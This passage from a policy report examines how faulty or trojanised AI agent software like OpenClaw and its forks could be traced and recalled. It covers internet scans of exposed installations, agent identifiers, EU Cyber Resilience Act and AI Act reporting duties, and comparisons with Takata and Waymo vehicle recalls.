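Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight that covered all three names. The scans found more than 30,000 different installations between 27 January and 8 February. The number of installations under the name Moltbot kept rising after the project became OpenClaw, and Cruz couldn't find out why. Some older versions could run without a password, so the people running them particularly needed a warning.

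SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, reported 40,214 OpenClaw installations on 9 February. These shared 28,663 network addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's count later passed 135,000. On 31 March, CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found 63,070 installations using Censys data.

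| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Installations | How it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Page titles with the two older names |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Total over 13 days, on the default port |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Several installations could share an address |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Later figure from the same company |
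| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Replies recognised as OpenClaw on four ports |

(A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections. OpenClaw normally uses 18789.)

The counts differ partly because OpenClaw was spreading quickly and partly because the scanners measured different things. Bitsight's total includes copies that were online for only a day, and it might count a copy twice if that copy moved to a new address. A search limited to certain ports misses copies whose owners chose a different port. The method used to recognize OpenClaw matters even more. According to CyberDesserts, a search that finds only programs announcing their own name can return a thousandth as many results as a broader one.

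CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 exposed copies with Censys's 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. Exposure may have fallen, but the two companies used different systems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. CyberDesserts also lists patching among the causes, but a patched copy still shows up in scans. Closing the port removes a copy from the count without repairing it.

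A scan would have limited value in a recall of the Shadanai fork. The scanner would count the fork as OpenClaw if it kept OpenClaw's control page, and might miss it if the publisher changed the page. It wouldn't detect the trojan in either case. Home computers and copies behind a private connection wouldn't appear in the scan.

An address doesn't necessarily identify the operator either. Bitsight can match many addresses to organisations, but about half the copies in the March count were hosted on Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu clouds, and those companies would have to pass any warning on to their customers. Asking people directly can find copies that a scan can't. CyberDesserts reports that in March, Chinese authorities told bank employees to declare any OpenClaw installations, including those on personal phones connected to company networks.

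### Giving each agent an identifier

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more direct way to connect an agent to the people responsible for it, using a unique identifier that would link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. An attached "agent card" could hold further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) applies the idea to *instances*, or particular running systems. A user account isn't precise enough to identify an instance because one person may run several agents from it.

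Suppose each installation of Ledgerhand, the invented fork of the email agent Mailhand, had its own identifier. The card for one installation, LH-0417, lists Ledgerhand 2.3, the parent Mailhand 1.4 and the model, while the issuer privately keeps the operator's email address. When someone discovers the faulty permission check, the issuer searches for cards that list either product and emails the operators. After updating, LH-0417 reports its new version, 2.4.

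Other parties could also use the identifier to warn the operator without knowing who the operator is. If LH-0417 tries to make a strange payment, the bank can report the identifier to the issuer, who contacts the operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such identifiers to the process numbers that an operating system uses to monitor or restrict one program without stopping the rest.

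Who should issue the identifiers depends on how people run the agent. A company that hosts an agent starts every copy and can number each one itself. For a program like OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers, the issuer could be the developers, the model provider or an independent registry. An identifier from the model provider would stop working if the user switched models. One from OpenClaw's developers would depend on each fork keeping the registration code, and the fork's users might not want to register with a project they had left.

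Anyone can delete that code from an open-source agent or make it report a false version. A digital signature would stop a fork from inventing a valid identifier, but not from using a stolen one. The axios trojan could run any command on an infected computer, so the attacker could have stolen an agent's signing key.

Online services could encourage developers to keep the identifiers by refusing agents that lack them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that this is easier for a service that deals only with agents. A shop that also serves people would first have to tell which visitors are agents, which is difficult when an agent uses an ordinary browser.

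Identifiers also create a privacy problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. If LH-0417 showed the same identifier to a bank, a shop and a clinic, the three could combine their records about its owner. Giving each service a different identifier would prevent this, but the issuer would still need a list connecting them, which would be valuable to thieves.

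Some of these benefits are already available. When an agent uses an email service, the owner often grants it an OAuth token, which gives it limited access that the service can cancel. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that such tokens could help trace incidents. The email service's records show which account granted the token, so the service can contact the owner, but they may not show the agent's version or whether it is a fork.

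### Remote updates and off switches

A notice works only if the operator acts on it. Automatic updates would repair more copies, but AWS points out that in the axios attack, organisations that automatically installed the latest version received the malicious one. Waiting before installing new releases would have protected them, since npm removed the malicious versions within hours, but it would also leave dangerous flaws open for longer after a fix is released.

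A remote off switch has a similar weakness, because anyone who controls it, including an attacker who stole the key, can stop every agent that obeys it. Stopping an agent halfway through a task, such as moving files or paying wages, could also cause harm. If the switch could send other commands, it would resemble the remote control that OSV's withdrawn record classed as malicious. A user who never agreed to such a channel would reasonably call it a back door, even if the publisher called it a support feature.

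Defenders can sometimes disable malware without touching the infected computers. In May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut off the channels that carried instructions to GlassWorm, malware aimed at software developers. OpenSourceMalware's hosts welcomed the operation but noted that nobody had explained its legal basis. Cutting off the instructions doesn't remove the malware, and it wouldn't stop an agent with an ordinary fault, which needs no outside instructions to do harm.

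A less intrusive option would be for each agent to download a signed public list of faulty versions every day and check whether its own version was on it. If so, the agent would warn the owner and pause risky actions until the owner decided what to do. The publisher wouldn't need to know who the owner was. An attacker who took over the list could still cause false alarms and pauses, but couldn't use it to run commands.

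The Shadanai fork could have kept such a check and matched its own name and version against the list on 31 March. That would have warned owners who still ran the fork, provided the trojan hadn't disabled the check. Owners who had already uninstalled the fork would have received no warning, even though the trojan might still have been on their computers.

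## Who must report and recall under European law

Owners of the compromised OpenClaw fork depended on security companies to publish warnings voluntarily. Two European Union laws make some warnings compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software, and the AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to what people use them for.

Suppose a group of volunteers develops Mailhand, the invented email agent, and gives it away. The accounting firm that forked it now sells Ledgerhand 2.3 to other businesses, and this version still has Mailhand's faulty permission check. One customer, a recruitment agency, replaces Ledgerhand's model, Quill, with another. The volunteers, the firm and the agency are all in the EU.

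### Who counts as the manufacturer

Most CRA duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The accounting firm is therefore the manufacturer of Ledgerhand, even though the volunteers wrote most of the code. An importer or distributor who sells someone else's product under a new name takes on the same duties, even if they don't change the code. They are therefore responsible for a fork they rename and sell, although the new name can hide it from a vulnerability scanner.

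The volunteers are not manufacturers, because the CRA covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Signs of commercial activity include charging for the program, selling support at a profit and demanding personal data for unrelated purposes. Regular releases and financial support from companies don't count by themselves. According to OpenSSF's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers*, an open-source component keeps its legal status when a manufacturer builds it into a product. The volunteers' position would change if they started selling an enterprise edition of Mailhand. Open Source For You gives selling an enterprise edition as one of its examples from the European Commission's guidance.

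A foundation that gives Mailhand lasting support could be an "open-source software steward", provided that Mailhand is intended for commercial use. A steward has to be a legal person, so a loose group of volunteers can't be one. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop. It must warn users only about severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as a break-in at its code server. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

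Hosting software in a public repository doesn't make the host a distributor either. The package registry npm was the only organisation that could reliably stop downloads of the compromised fork, but the CRA wouldn't require it to do so just because it hosted the fork.

Hosted agents are mostly outside the CRA too. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission's guidance excludes software that users only access remotely. The product rules would not apply to a company that runs Mailhand 1.4 on its own servers and offers it through a web page, although a separate directive covers larger cloud providers. KimiClaw can run in the cloud or connect to a local copy of OpenClaw, so the CRA could cover some uses of it and not others.

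### What a model swap changes

Under the CRA, a "substantial modification" is a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change and then supplies the product commercially becomes the manufacturer of the changed part. If the change affects the security of the whole product, they become responsible for all of it.

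The recruitment agency only uses its copy of Ledgerhand, so swapping the model doesn't make the agency a manufacturer, even if the new model is much more likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email. If the agency sold its version to other agencies, it could become a manufacturer, depending partly on whether the accounting firm had foreseen such swaps in its risk assessment. A firm that offers a menu of models has presumably foreseen swaps between them. A customer who edits the code to connect an unsupported model is more likely to have made a substantial modification.

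The rule also applies to the firm's own updates. A substantially modified product needs a new conformity assessment, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. But a security update that only reduces risk is not a substantial modification, so the firm could fix the permission check in Ledgerhand 2.4 without a new assessment. Adding a tool that pays invoices might require one, since new features often give attackers more ways to break in.

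Quill is probably not part of the product. The CRA counts remote processing as part of the product only if the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for it, and Quill belongs to another company, Inkwell. If an attack succeeded only because of a weakness in Quill, the accounting firm could argue that Ledgerhand had no vulnerability to report.

### Telling the maintainer

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains it. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. This rule could get a fix from a commercial product back to the volunteers who maintain the component, who could then release it to everyone.

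However, this duty may not apply to forks. *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches*, a blog post about the Commission's draft guidance, quotes a passage exempting manufacturers that have forked a component and no longer depend on its maintainer for updates. Under that exemption, the accounting firm could find the faulty check and repair Ledgerhand without telling Mailhand's volunteers. The Commission replaced the draft in July 2026, and even the final guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

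Mailhand's volunteers don't have to warn the accounting firm in return, and the firm doesn't have to warn the makers of other forks. Each manufacturer must instead take reasonable care over the components it uses, for example by checking vulnerability databases. Those databases often omit forks, as happened in the async-tar case.

Manufacturers still have a financial reason to send repairs upstream. A Linux Foundation survey (2026) found that organisations with private forks spent an average of $258,000 on them per release cycle. It also found that 51% of organisations passively relied on upstream projects for security fixes, but those fixes don't reach a fork unless somebody copies them across.

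### The reporting deadlines

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting their products' security to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission.

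| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a repair or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

If a researcher tells the accounting firm about the faulty check and nobody has exploited it, the firm does not have to report it. If the firm learns at 10:00 on Monday that an attacker has exploited it against a customer, it must send the early warning by 10:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Thursday.

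The firm must also inform affected customers and, where appropriate, all customers. The CRA sets no deadline in hours for this. If the firm is too slow, the CSIRT may inform customers itself, though it would need some way to reach them.

The definition of a severe incident covers events that damage a product's ability to protect important data or functions, whether or not an attacker caused them. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act. If an agent deletes a customer's database by mistake, the manufacturer could therefore have to report it. It is less clear whether the manufacturer would have to report an agent misreading an invoice and paying ten times the amount owed, because the data may remain intact and confidential.

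The reporting duty also applies to old products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A manufacturer doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September.

As the CRA is worded, the reseller of Brindle, the repackaged Mailhand, would have its own duty to report once it knew that attackers were exploiting the check in its product. The reporting form has a field for a CVE number, so officials could connect Brindle with Ledgerhand if both companies gave the same number. Otherwise, somebody would have to recognise the same fault in two separately written descriptions.

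### How the reporting platform has worked

Manufacturers file their reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA. It opened on time on 11 September, although ENISA had published the address only the day before. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, states that the platform is available only in English and that companies can't connect their own software to it, so someone has to enter each report by hand. A company representative can file up to 20 reports before the CSIRT has confirmed that they represent the manufacturer, which avoids delays in an emergency.

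The platform's countdown for the fuller notification wrongly runs for 48 hours from the early warning, instead of 72 hours from when the manufacturer became aware. If the accounting firm learned of an attack at 10:00 on Monday and sent its early warning at noon, the platform would show a deadline of noon on Wednesday, 22 hours too soon. ENISA plans to correct this. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's account of the launch, the platform also didn't record when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so a company needs its own records to prove it met the deadline.

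The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, which would be the most useful kind for tracing forks. The CRA allows anyone to report a vulnerability, whether or not an attacker has used it. For now, a researcher who found Mailhand's fault in five forks must contact a national CSIRT directly. If the researcher has evidence of exploitation, the CSIRT must pass the report to the manufacturer without undue delay.

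ENISA's page doesn't give the number of notifications received, so readers can't judge from it how many manufacturers are complying. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028. Many manufacturers may not know they have to comply, as 66% of respondents in the Linux Foundation's survey were unfamiliar with the CRA.

### Recall and withdrawal

The CRA takes its definitions of recall and withdrawal from the EU's general law on product inspections. A recall aims to bring back a product that has already reached its users, while a withdrawal aims to stop a product still in the supply chain from reaching anyone else. Bringing back a program makes little sense when the user can keep a copy.

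The AI Act's definition of a recall suits software better, because it covers taking a system out of service or disabling its use as well as returning it to its provider. For Ledgerhand 2.3, removing the download would be a withdrawal, and disabling the copies that customers already have would be a recall.

The CRA and the AI Act both require companies to act without waiting for an order. Under the CRA, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not meet the security requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. Article 20 of the AI Act places a similar duty on the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the equivalent of the manufacturer. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers (the organisations that use the system). If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate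 and inform the authorities, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act's recall duty covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Ledgerhand sorts email and pays invoices, which fits neither category, so it would normally not be high-risk. Most personal agents probably aren't either. Open-source systems are largely exempt unless someone supplies them for a high-risk or otherwise specially regulated use.

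Suppose the recruitment agency now tells its copy of Ledgerhand to rank job applicants. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, and the accounting firm never intended Ledgerhand for it. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The agency would then be responsible for correcting or disabling the system, although it didn't write the code and may not know that Mailhand exists. The accounting firm would have to give the agency the information it needs to do this, unless the firm had clearly stated that customers must not turn Ledgerhand into a high-risk system.

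Article 25 also covers systems that are high-risk from the start. If the firm sold a version of Ledgerhand for hiring, a company that put its own name on that version would become its provider, although the two could divide the duties differently by contract. A customer that swapped the model could also become the provider if the firm hadn't planned for the swap in its conformity assessment and the new model affected compliance. Unlike the CRA, the AI Act can impose these duties on a customer that never supplies the system to anyone else.

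### Serious incidents and the postponed rules

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

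A vulnerability that has caused no harm doesn't trigger Article 73. If Ledgerhand were high-risk and its faulty check exposed applicants' data, Article 73 might require the provider to report a breach of fundamental rights, but it wouldn't require a report if a tester found the fault before any data was exposed.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has postponed much of this. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026.

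It is unclear whether providers of stand-alone systems must report under Article 73 before December 2027, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the same chapter as the postponed requirements. A provider could argue that no stand-alone system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody has to report. An authority could answer that the EU would not have left the reporting duty in place if it had no effect.

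| Duty | Volunteers | Accounting firm | Recruitment agency | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA: report exploited flaws and severe incidents | No | Yes | No | 11 September 2026 |
| CRA: tell a component's maintainer | No | Perhaps not, for a fork | No | 11 December 2027 |
| CRA: correct, withdraw or recall | No | Yes | No | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: report serious incidents | No | Only if Ledgerhand is high-risk | If it ranks applicants | 2 August 2026, with the doubt above |
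| AI Act: correct, withdraw, disable or recall | No | Only if Ledgerhand is high-risk | If it ranks applicants | 2 December 2027 |

In December 2026, the accounting firm's duty to report under the CRA is the only duty in the table that clearly binds anyone in this chain. The stewards' reporting duty also starts on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then will generally be exempt from the rest of the CRA unless someone substantially modifies them later, so the CRA's recall rule may never apply to copies of Ledgerhand sold today.

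### Duties on model developers

If the fault is in Quill, different rules apply. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Inkwell would have this duty if Quill were powerful enough, but the accounting firm would not take it on by connecting Ledgerhand to Quill.

Two American state laws also focus on the model's developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so an ordinary fault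 in a permission check would not have to be reported. Selling a renamed fork of an agent creates no duty under either law, whereas under the CRA it makes the seller a manufacturer.

### No public record of forks

Neither European law appears to require anyone to publish a list of a product's forks. The CRA requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, but they don't have to publish it. Authorities can request SBOMs for a study of Europe's dependence on particular components, but they may pass on only anonymised totals.

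Authorities can also ask a company who supplied it with a product and, where the information is available, which companies it supplied. Companies must be able to answer for ten years. Authorities could use the answers to trace a chain of commercial resellers, but the rule covers only "economic operators", meaning businesses and others with duties under the CRA. Mailhand's volunteers have no such duties, so the accounting firm might not have to name them. The firm wouldn't have to name the recruitment agency as a customer, because the agency is only a user.

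Two public databases come closer. ENISA adds a reported vulnerability to the European vulnerability database once a fix or workaround exists, but only if the vulnerability is already publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. The AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, where each entry shows the system's trade name and whether the provider has recalled it. The entry has no field for the system it was derived from, so someone who saw that Ledgerhand had been recalled would not learn from the entry that Brindle needed checking.

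The CRA requires a manufacturer's final report on an exploited vulnerability to describe the fix it has made available, but not to state how many users have installed it. The report therefore doesn't show whether customers are safe. US vehicle law, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report how many recalled vehicles they have repaired.

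## Vehicle recalls: from Takata airbags to driverless cars

A carmaker that recalls a model in the United States can usually find the owner of each faulty car, because every car has a unique identification number and the states record who owns it. Millions of recalled cars still stay on the road unrepaired. Recalls of driverless cars are more like recalls of agent software, because the faulty part is a program that the manufacturer can replace remotely.

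### From a faulty part to a registered owner

The vehicle identification number (VIN) on a modern car has 17 characters. The first three identify the manufacturer, and the next five describe the car, including its model and engine. The ninth is a check digit that catches most typing errors. The tenth gives the model year, the eleventh gives the factory, and the last six are normally a serial number. A VIN is a name-based identifier because the manufacturer assigns it, but it belongs to a single car and stays with that car when the owner sells it. By contrast, every copy of Mailhand 1.4 has the same name.

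The VIN doesn't show who made the airbag, so finding the owners takes several sets of records:

1. The supplier of a faulty part works out which carmakers bought it.
2. Each carmaker searches its production records for the VINs of cars that contain the part. If the records aren't detailed enough, it takes all the cars from the relevant period.
3. The carmaker matches these VINs with state registration records to get names and addresses.
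4. A dealer repairs the car and reports its VIN to the carmaker, which pays for the work.

A recall begins with a decision that a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The manufacturer usually makes that decision, sometimes under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA can investigate, demand information and, if the manufacturer still disagrees, order a recall.

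A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA under Part 573 of the federal transport regulations. The report describes the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) also requires quarterly progress reports and lists of owners, and bans the sale of new vehicles that have the defect. The Code's *Defect and noncompliance responsibility* makes the carmaker responsible for every part the car originally came with, whoever made it. An owner therefore doesn't need to know who supplied the airbag, but a buyer of Brindle, the repackaged Mailhand, may miss a warning that mentions only Mailhand.

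Part 577 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Notification*, governs the letters to owners, including follow-up letters and the label on the envelope. The manufacturer normally has 60 days to send them. It must repair or replace the car or refund the owner, free of charge unless the car is more than 15 years old. A rule in the Federal Register (2013) also made large manufacturers put recall information online, where anyone can enter a VIN to see whether that car still needs a recall repair.

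NHTSA publishes completion rates based on manufacturers' reports for the first eight quarters. Owners can still get the repair after that, so the final rate may be higher. NHTSA advises against comparing the rates of different manufacturers or recalls, partly because some repairs have to wait for parts.

### Takata's inflators

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators for many carmakers. An inflator burns a propellant to fill the airbag with gas during a crash. Takata's propellant was a form of ammonium nitrate (btw.media, 2026). Years of heat and humidity can make the airbags explode when they deploy, according to NHTSA's *Takata Recall Spotlight*. The metal fragments can kill the car's occupants.

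By January 2021 the Takata recall covered about 67 million inflators in the cars of 19 manufacturers, according to NHTSA. A car's brand did not show whether it had a recalled inflator. Takata's sales records could show which carmakers had bought the inflators, but only the carmakers' own records could identify the affected cars by VIN.

Because replacement inflators were scarce, NHTSA divided the recalls into 12 priority groups. Older cars in hot, humid places were the most dangerous because their propellant had been exposed to those conditions the longest. Owners in cooler states had to wait, even if their cars had the same inflator.

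Climate still determines which cars are recalled. In November 2026, Honda recalled 810,592 Honda and Acura vehicles first sold or registered in 14 US states and territories, according to Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026). Their inflators contain a drying agent, unlike those in the earlier recalls. Honda knew of no ruptures, but its long-term monitoring had found the propellant breaking down in certain regions. Two identical 2013 Accords could therefore differ in recall status because of where their owners lived, so factory records alone could not identify the recalled cars.

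| Date | Progress of the Takata recalls | Deaths counted in the US |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 12.5 million inflators replaced, of about 69 million due for recall | 11 |
| January 2021 | About 50 million inflators repaired or otherwise accounted for, of 67 million | 18 |
| 2026 | More than 5 million vehicles still unrepaired in February | 28 |

These figures measure different things. The 18% that Claims Journal (2016) gives for the first row is a share of all the inflators that NHTSA expected to recall eventually, including many not yet recalled. The 2021 figure works out to about 75%, but "accounted for" can include cars that no longer exist. The latest figure counts vehicles instead of inflators, and some vehicles have two. It comes from *Millions Still Driving Vehicles With Deadly Takata Airbags* (2026), an article on a car-price website, so it is less reliable than NHTSA's own figures.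 The website also reports that Stellantis was telling owners of 225,000 older Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles not to drive them until they were repaired.

### Parts that the factory record doesn't show

A carmaker's records describe the car as it left the factory. If a repair shop later installs an inflator from a scrapped car, the Takata recall still lists that inflator under the scrapped car's VIN. The owner of the repaired car could look up its VIN, find no open recall and still have a dangerous inflator.

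Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reports 11 deaths from Chinese-made replacement inflators marked DTN60DB. The first ten deaths were in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas. The eleventh, in August 2026, was in a Chevrolet Equinox, a model in which NHTSA had not previously known of a death from these inflators. Takata didn't make them and the carmakers didn't install them, so neither could supply a list of affected VINs, and someone has to inspect a car to find out whether it has one.

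This is the closest that cars come to the problem of agents whose owners have changed them since the supplier wrote the SBOM.

### Why recalled cars stay unrepaired

NHTSA reported in 2021 that 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had received the repair, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Nearly a third had not, even though the repair was free and the manufacturers had the vehicle identification numbers (VINs).

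Age is one of the main reasons recalled vehicles go unrepaired. In a 2018 update on Takata, NHTSA noted that owners of older vehicles were much less likely to get recall repairs. It also reported that when two carmakers found a new address for a car, the car had a new owner 73% of the time, so a letter to the old address would often have gone to someone who no longer had it. Other factors include the type of vehicle, the subject of the recall and delays in getting parts.

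Better contact methods can help. According to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls*, 23 states had sent letters to owners with the manufacturers or agreed to do so. One insurance company wrote to customers whose cars still needed repairs, and the completion percentage was 17 times what the carmaker would have expected from an ordinary letter. If an ordinary letter gets 0.5% of the remaining owners to act, that is still only 8.5%. Letters sent years into a recall also go mainly to people who ignored earlier ones or never received them.

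NHTSA (2025) uses a statistical model to identify high-risk recalls that are underperforming. It also agreed to a GAO recommendation to plan regular research into what makes owners get repairs. GAO still listed the recommendation as open after a July 2025 update from NHTSA.

On 1 December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked officials in 56 states and territories to require recall repairs when owners renew a registration, have an inspection or transfer a car, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*. This would reach later owners even if the manufacturer sent recall letters to the wrong address. It could also leave people who can't easily get to a dealer without a car, unless states made exceptions when parts were unavailable.

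### A recall defined by software releases

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, operates driverless taxis. In the autumn of 2025, some of them passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the taxis slowed or stopped for the buses but then set off again too early.

The fault came from a combination of old and new code. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. A search for the old feature alone would have flagged earlier releases that didn't behave this way. A program that traces a fault through forks, like the one Lefeuvre and colleagues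 built, would have to start from the change that triggered the behavior.

Waymo recalled the software releases from 20 August up to, but not including, the one of 5 November, which were in 3,067 cars capable of driving without a person. The recall report lists the dates of those two releases in the field for production dates, which normally describes a factory's output. The estimated share of vehicles with the defect is 100%, since they all ran the faulty software. Waymo could identify every car because it owned them all and knew which release each one was running.

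NHTSA's first estimate of the number of vehicles was less exact. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October in response to media reports and estimated that 2,000 vehicles were involved (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December it issued *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to find out how far the problem extended and whether there had been similar incidents.

By then Waymo had already installed the update. It decided on 30 October to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the usual schedule, and sent it to the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall report is dated 10 December, 23 days after the last car received the update. Waymo didn't have to write to any owners or dealers, but the recall put the fault on the public record.

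### Whether the fault returned

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the update. On 12 January 2026, one stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, states that the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

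In this case the car did stop, and the immediate mistake was a person's. The failure differed from the one in Waymo's recall report, even though the result looked the same. Investigators could not have learned this from a record of the software version. They needed the car's question and the human assistant's answer, much as they would need an agent's log to find out whether a person had approved a harmful action.

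In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" on 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) notes that the total number isn't public and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

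The incidents that continued after Waymo's update show that installing a fix on every car isn't enough to establish that the behavior has stopped. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. Waymo had widely deployed the faulty release for only about two months before it finished installing the fix, while NHTSA had almost a year afterwards to find more incidents. Judging whether the rate fell would require knowing how many incidents occurred in each period and how often the cars met a stopped school bus.

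Outsiders could notice the problem because they had their own evidence. The Austin bus had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, and the city's school district had documented 19 violations. Outsiders can't observe an agent that works inside a company's email system, so the agent's owner may have to depend on the developer's tests or search the logs.

### Freeways and flooded roads

Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had added safeguards, but on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes an update that made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless cars had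 the update by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It then issued a new recall for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy in late November. The incidents resembled those in the earlier recall but may have had a different cause.

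In another recall, for cars that could drive into floodwater, Waymo defined the affected population as the system before "operational changes made on April 20, 2026", rather than by software release. According to NHTSA, the changes were stricter weather limits and new maps. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because it didn't describe a permanent remedy.

| Fault | Vehicles | How Waymo defined the population | Remedy |
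|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Driverless cars with releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November | Update installed 5–17 November 2025 |
| Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | Driverless cars before the changes of 20 April 2026 | Weather limits and new maps, with a permanent remedy to follow |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Cars capable of driverless freeway operation | Update installed 16–29 June 2026 |
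| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Apparently the whole fleet | Freeway driving stopped, with an update to follow |

The temporary remedies would suit agents too. If Mailhand's developers needed a month to repair the permission check, they could tell owners to turn off the tool that runs commands. Owners would lose a feature, but they would be safe from this fault in the meantime.

### What agent software could borrow

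The form for a US recall report has a section for listing the manufacturers that bought a defective part to install in new vehicles. Commercial suppliers of agent software could likewise be required to list their business customers in defect reports. If a version of Quill, the invented model, turned out to be faulty, Inkwell, which sells access to it, could name the accounting firm in its report, and the firm could warn Ledgerhand's customers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities ask a company which businesses it supplied. If the defect report included that list, they wouldn't have to ask.

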